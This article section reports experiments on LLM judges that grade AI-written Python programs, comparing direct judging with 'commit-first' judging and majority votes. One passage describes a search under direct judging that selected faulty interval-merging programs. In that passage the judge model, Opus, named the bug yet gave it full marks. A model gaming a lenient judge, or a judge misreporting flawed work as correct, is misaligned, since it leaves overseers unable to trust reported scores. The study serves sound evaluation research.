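Gozel tested commit-first judging on four small Python tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best became the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests the search could use, and the other half came from a judge, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests checked whether the program was correct.

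For direct judging, Gozel used a standard setup from DeepEval, a popular software package for evaluating models. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Direct judging, two runs | Commit-first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so there were no errors for a judge to miss.

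The interval task was to combine ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. When Opus judged the programs directly, the winning program also combined 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. Opus found the line that caused this, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When Opus had to write its own program first, it wrote a correct one, and every faulty program lost its high score.

The duration task was to read lengths of time written as text. Opus's own program wrongly accepted badly formed text and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one commit-first run, Sonnet's final programs also passed two thirds of the hidden checks, though their combined score from the judge and visible tests was 0.99. In the other run, they scored 0.958 on the hidden checks. Both direct-judging runs ended with fully correct programs.

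Gozel concludes that commit-first judging replaces the candidate's errors with the judge's own. The duration task supports this, but it is one task with two runs. The counts also overstate the evidence, because Opus solved each task once per run and used that solution to judge all 96 programs, so a single mistake could produce dozens of bad verdicts.

Few developers seem to use commit-first judging. Gozel examined the default judge set-ups in eight evaluation packages and found 24 that graded tasks where committing to an answer would make sense, but none used the method. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the response already in view, the set-up in which the judge is most likely to copy from the response. Those nine prompts share a spelling mistake, which suggests that developers copied them from one original. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators,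 so she has a commercial interest in such findings, but she has published the evidence needed to check them.

### Testing whether the judge can solve the task

The method depends on the judge's own answer, so it makes sense to test that answer first. Gozel had each judge attempt every task three times and scored the attempts with the hidden tests. The twelve attempts cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

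| Task | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 1 of 3 correct | 3 of 3 correct |
| Reading durations | 0 of 3 correct | 0 of 3 correct |

Haiku, the cheaper judge, was also much harder to mislead than Opus on the interval task, although Gozel ran Haiku only once. With Haiku as the direct judge, only four of the 96 programs scored well while failing the hidden tests, compared with 90 and 93 for Opus.

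Gozel argues that the solving test predicts where commit-first judging is safe. The test matches the failure on the duration task. But Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, and commit-first judging still worked in both runs. If Opus's true success rate were one in three, it would write a correct program in both runs only one time in nine. Either Opus was lucky or three attempts were too few to measure its ability.

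Three attempts give a very rough estimate of how often a judge can solve a task. A judge that solves it 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and one that solves it 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. Even with 100 test questions, a measured solving accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about five percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a judge that solves 66% of the questions from one that solves 50%, but not from one that solves 60%.

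The test also requires some known answers, which can come from a small sample that a person has checked. The sample should resemble the questions the judge will grade, because a judge with a good average over many subjects can still fail at one kind of task, as Opus did with durations.

A developer can use the same sample to test whether solving first is worthwhile. The judge grades responses known to be right or wrong, first directly and then by comparison with its own answers, and the developer counts both kinds of error under each method. The measured rates can then replace the assumed ones in the 100-question example.

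### When the judge fails the test

A judge that can't solve enough of the questions can abstain when an answer differs from its own, instead of rejecting it. In the 100-question example, 57 of the candidate's answers match the judge's, and all 57 are correct. The other 43 consist of 24 correct answers and 19 wrong ones. If the judge leaves those 43 undecided, it makes no false rejections, and a person has to check 43 answers instead of 100. The accepted answers are all correct only because the example assumes that the judge and the candidate never make the same mistake.

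Checking those 43 answers can also produce verified references, which worked almost as well as human-written ones in the finance experiment. The candidate's answer is correct on 24 of the questions and the judge's on another three, so a person would have to write new answers for only the remaining 16. This work is most worthwhile when many candidates will answer the same questions.

When the aim is to choose the best answer, the judge can solve the problem itself and add its answer to a vote. Stephan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two candidate answers. They compared the judge's choice between the two with a majority vote among the two candidates and the judge's own answer. For the four large judges they examined, the majority vote was on average at least as accurate as the judge's choice, with the clearest advantage for Qwen 2.5 14B and 72B.

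A majority vote among the two candidates' answers and the judge's own limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. If both candidates give the correct answer and the judge gets it wrong, the correct answer still wins by two to one. A judge that compared each candidate with its own answer would reject both. The vote picks a wrong answer when two of the three make the same mistake, and it gives no majority when all three answers differ.

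Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, also found that a judge added little to a majority vote. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, choose among answers from four versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. On 500 school mathematics questions, the judge was correct 56.8% of the time and the majority vote was correct 55.8% of the time. On 300 factual questions with supporting documents, the figures were 15.7% and 15.3%. In a further test on 30 factual questions, the judge scored ten percentage points lower than the vote, a difference of only three questions.

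They then limited when the judge could overrule the majority. On factual questions, the majority answer stood unless it was missing from the documents and an alternative appeared there word for word. On mathematics questions, the judge had to derive and check its own numerical answer, which then replaced the majority's. Accuracy rose to 17.3% on the factual questions and 58.2% on mathematics. The improvement over the majority vote on mathematics is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.4-point lead over the unrestricted judge could be.
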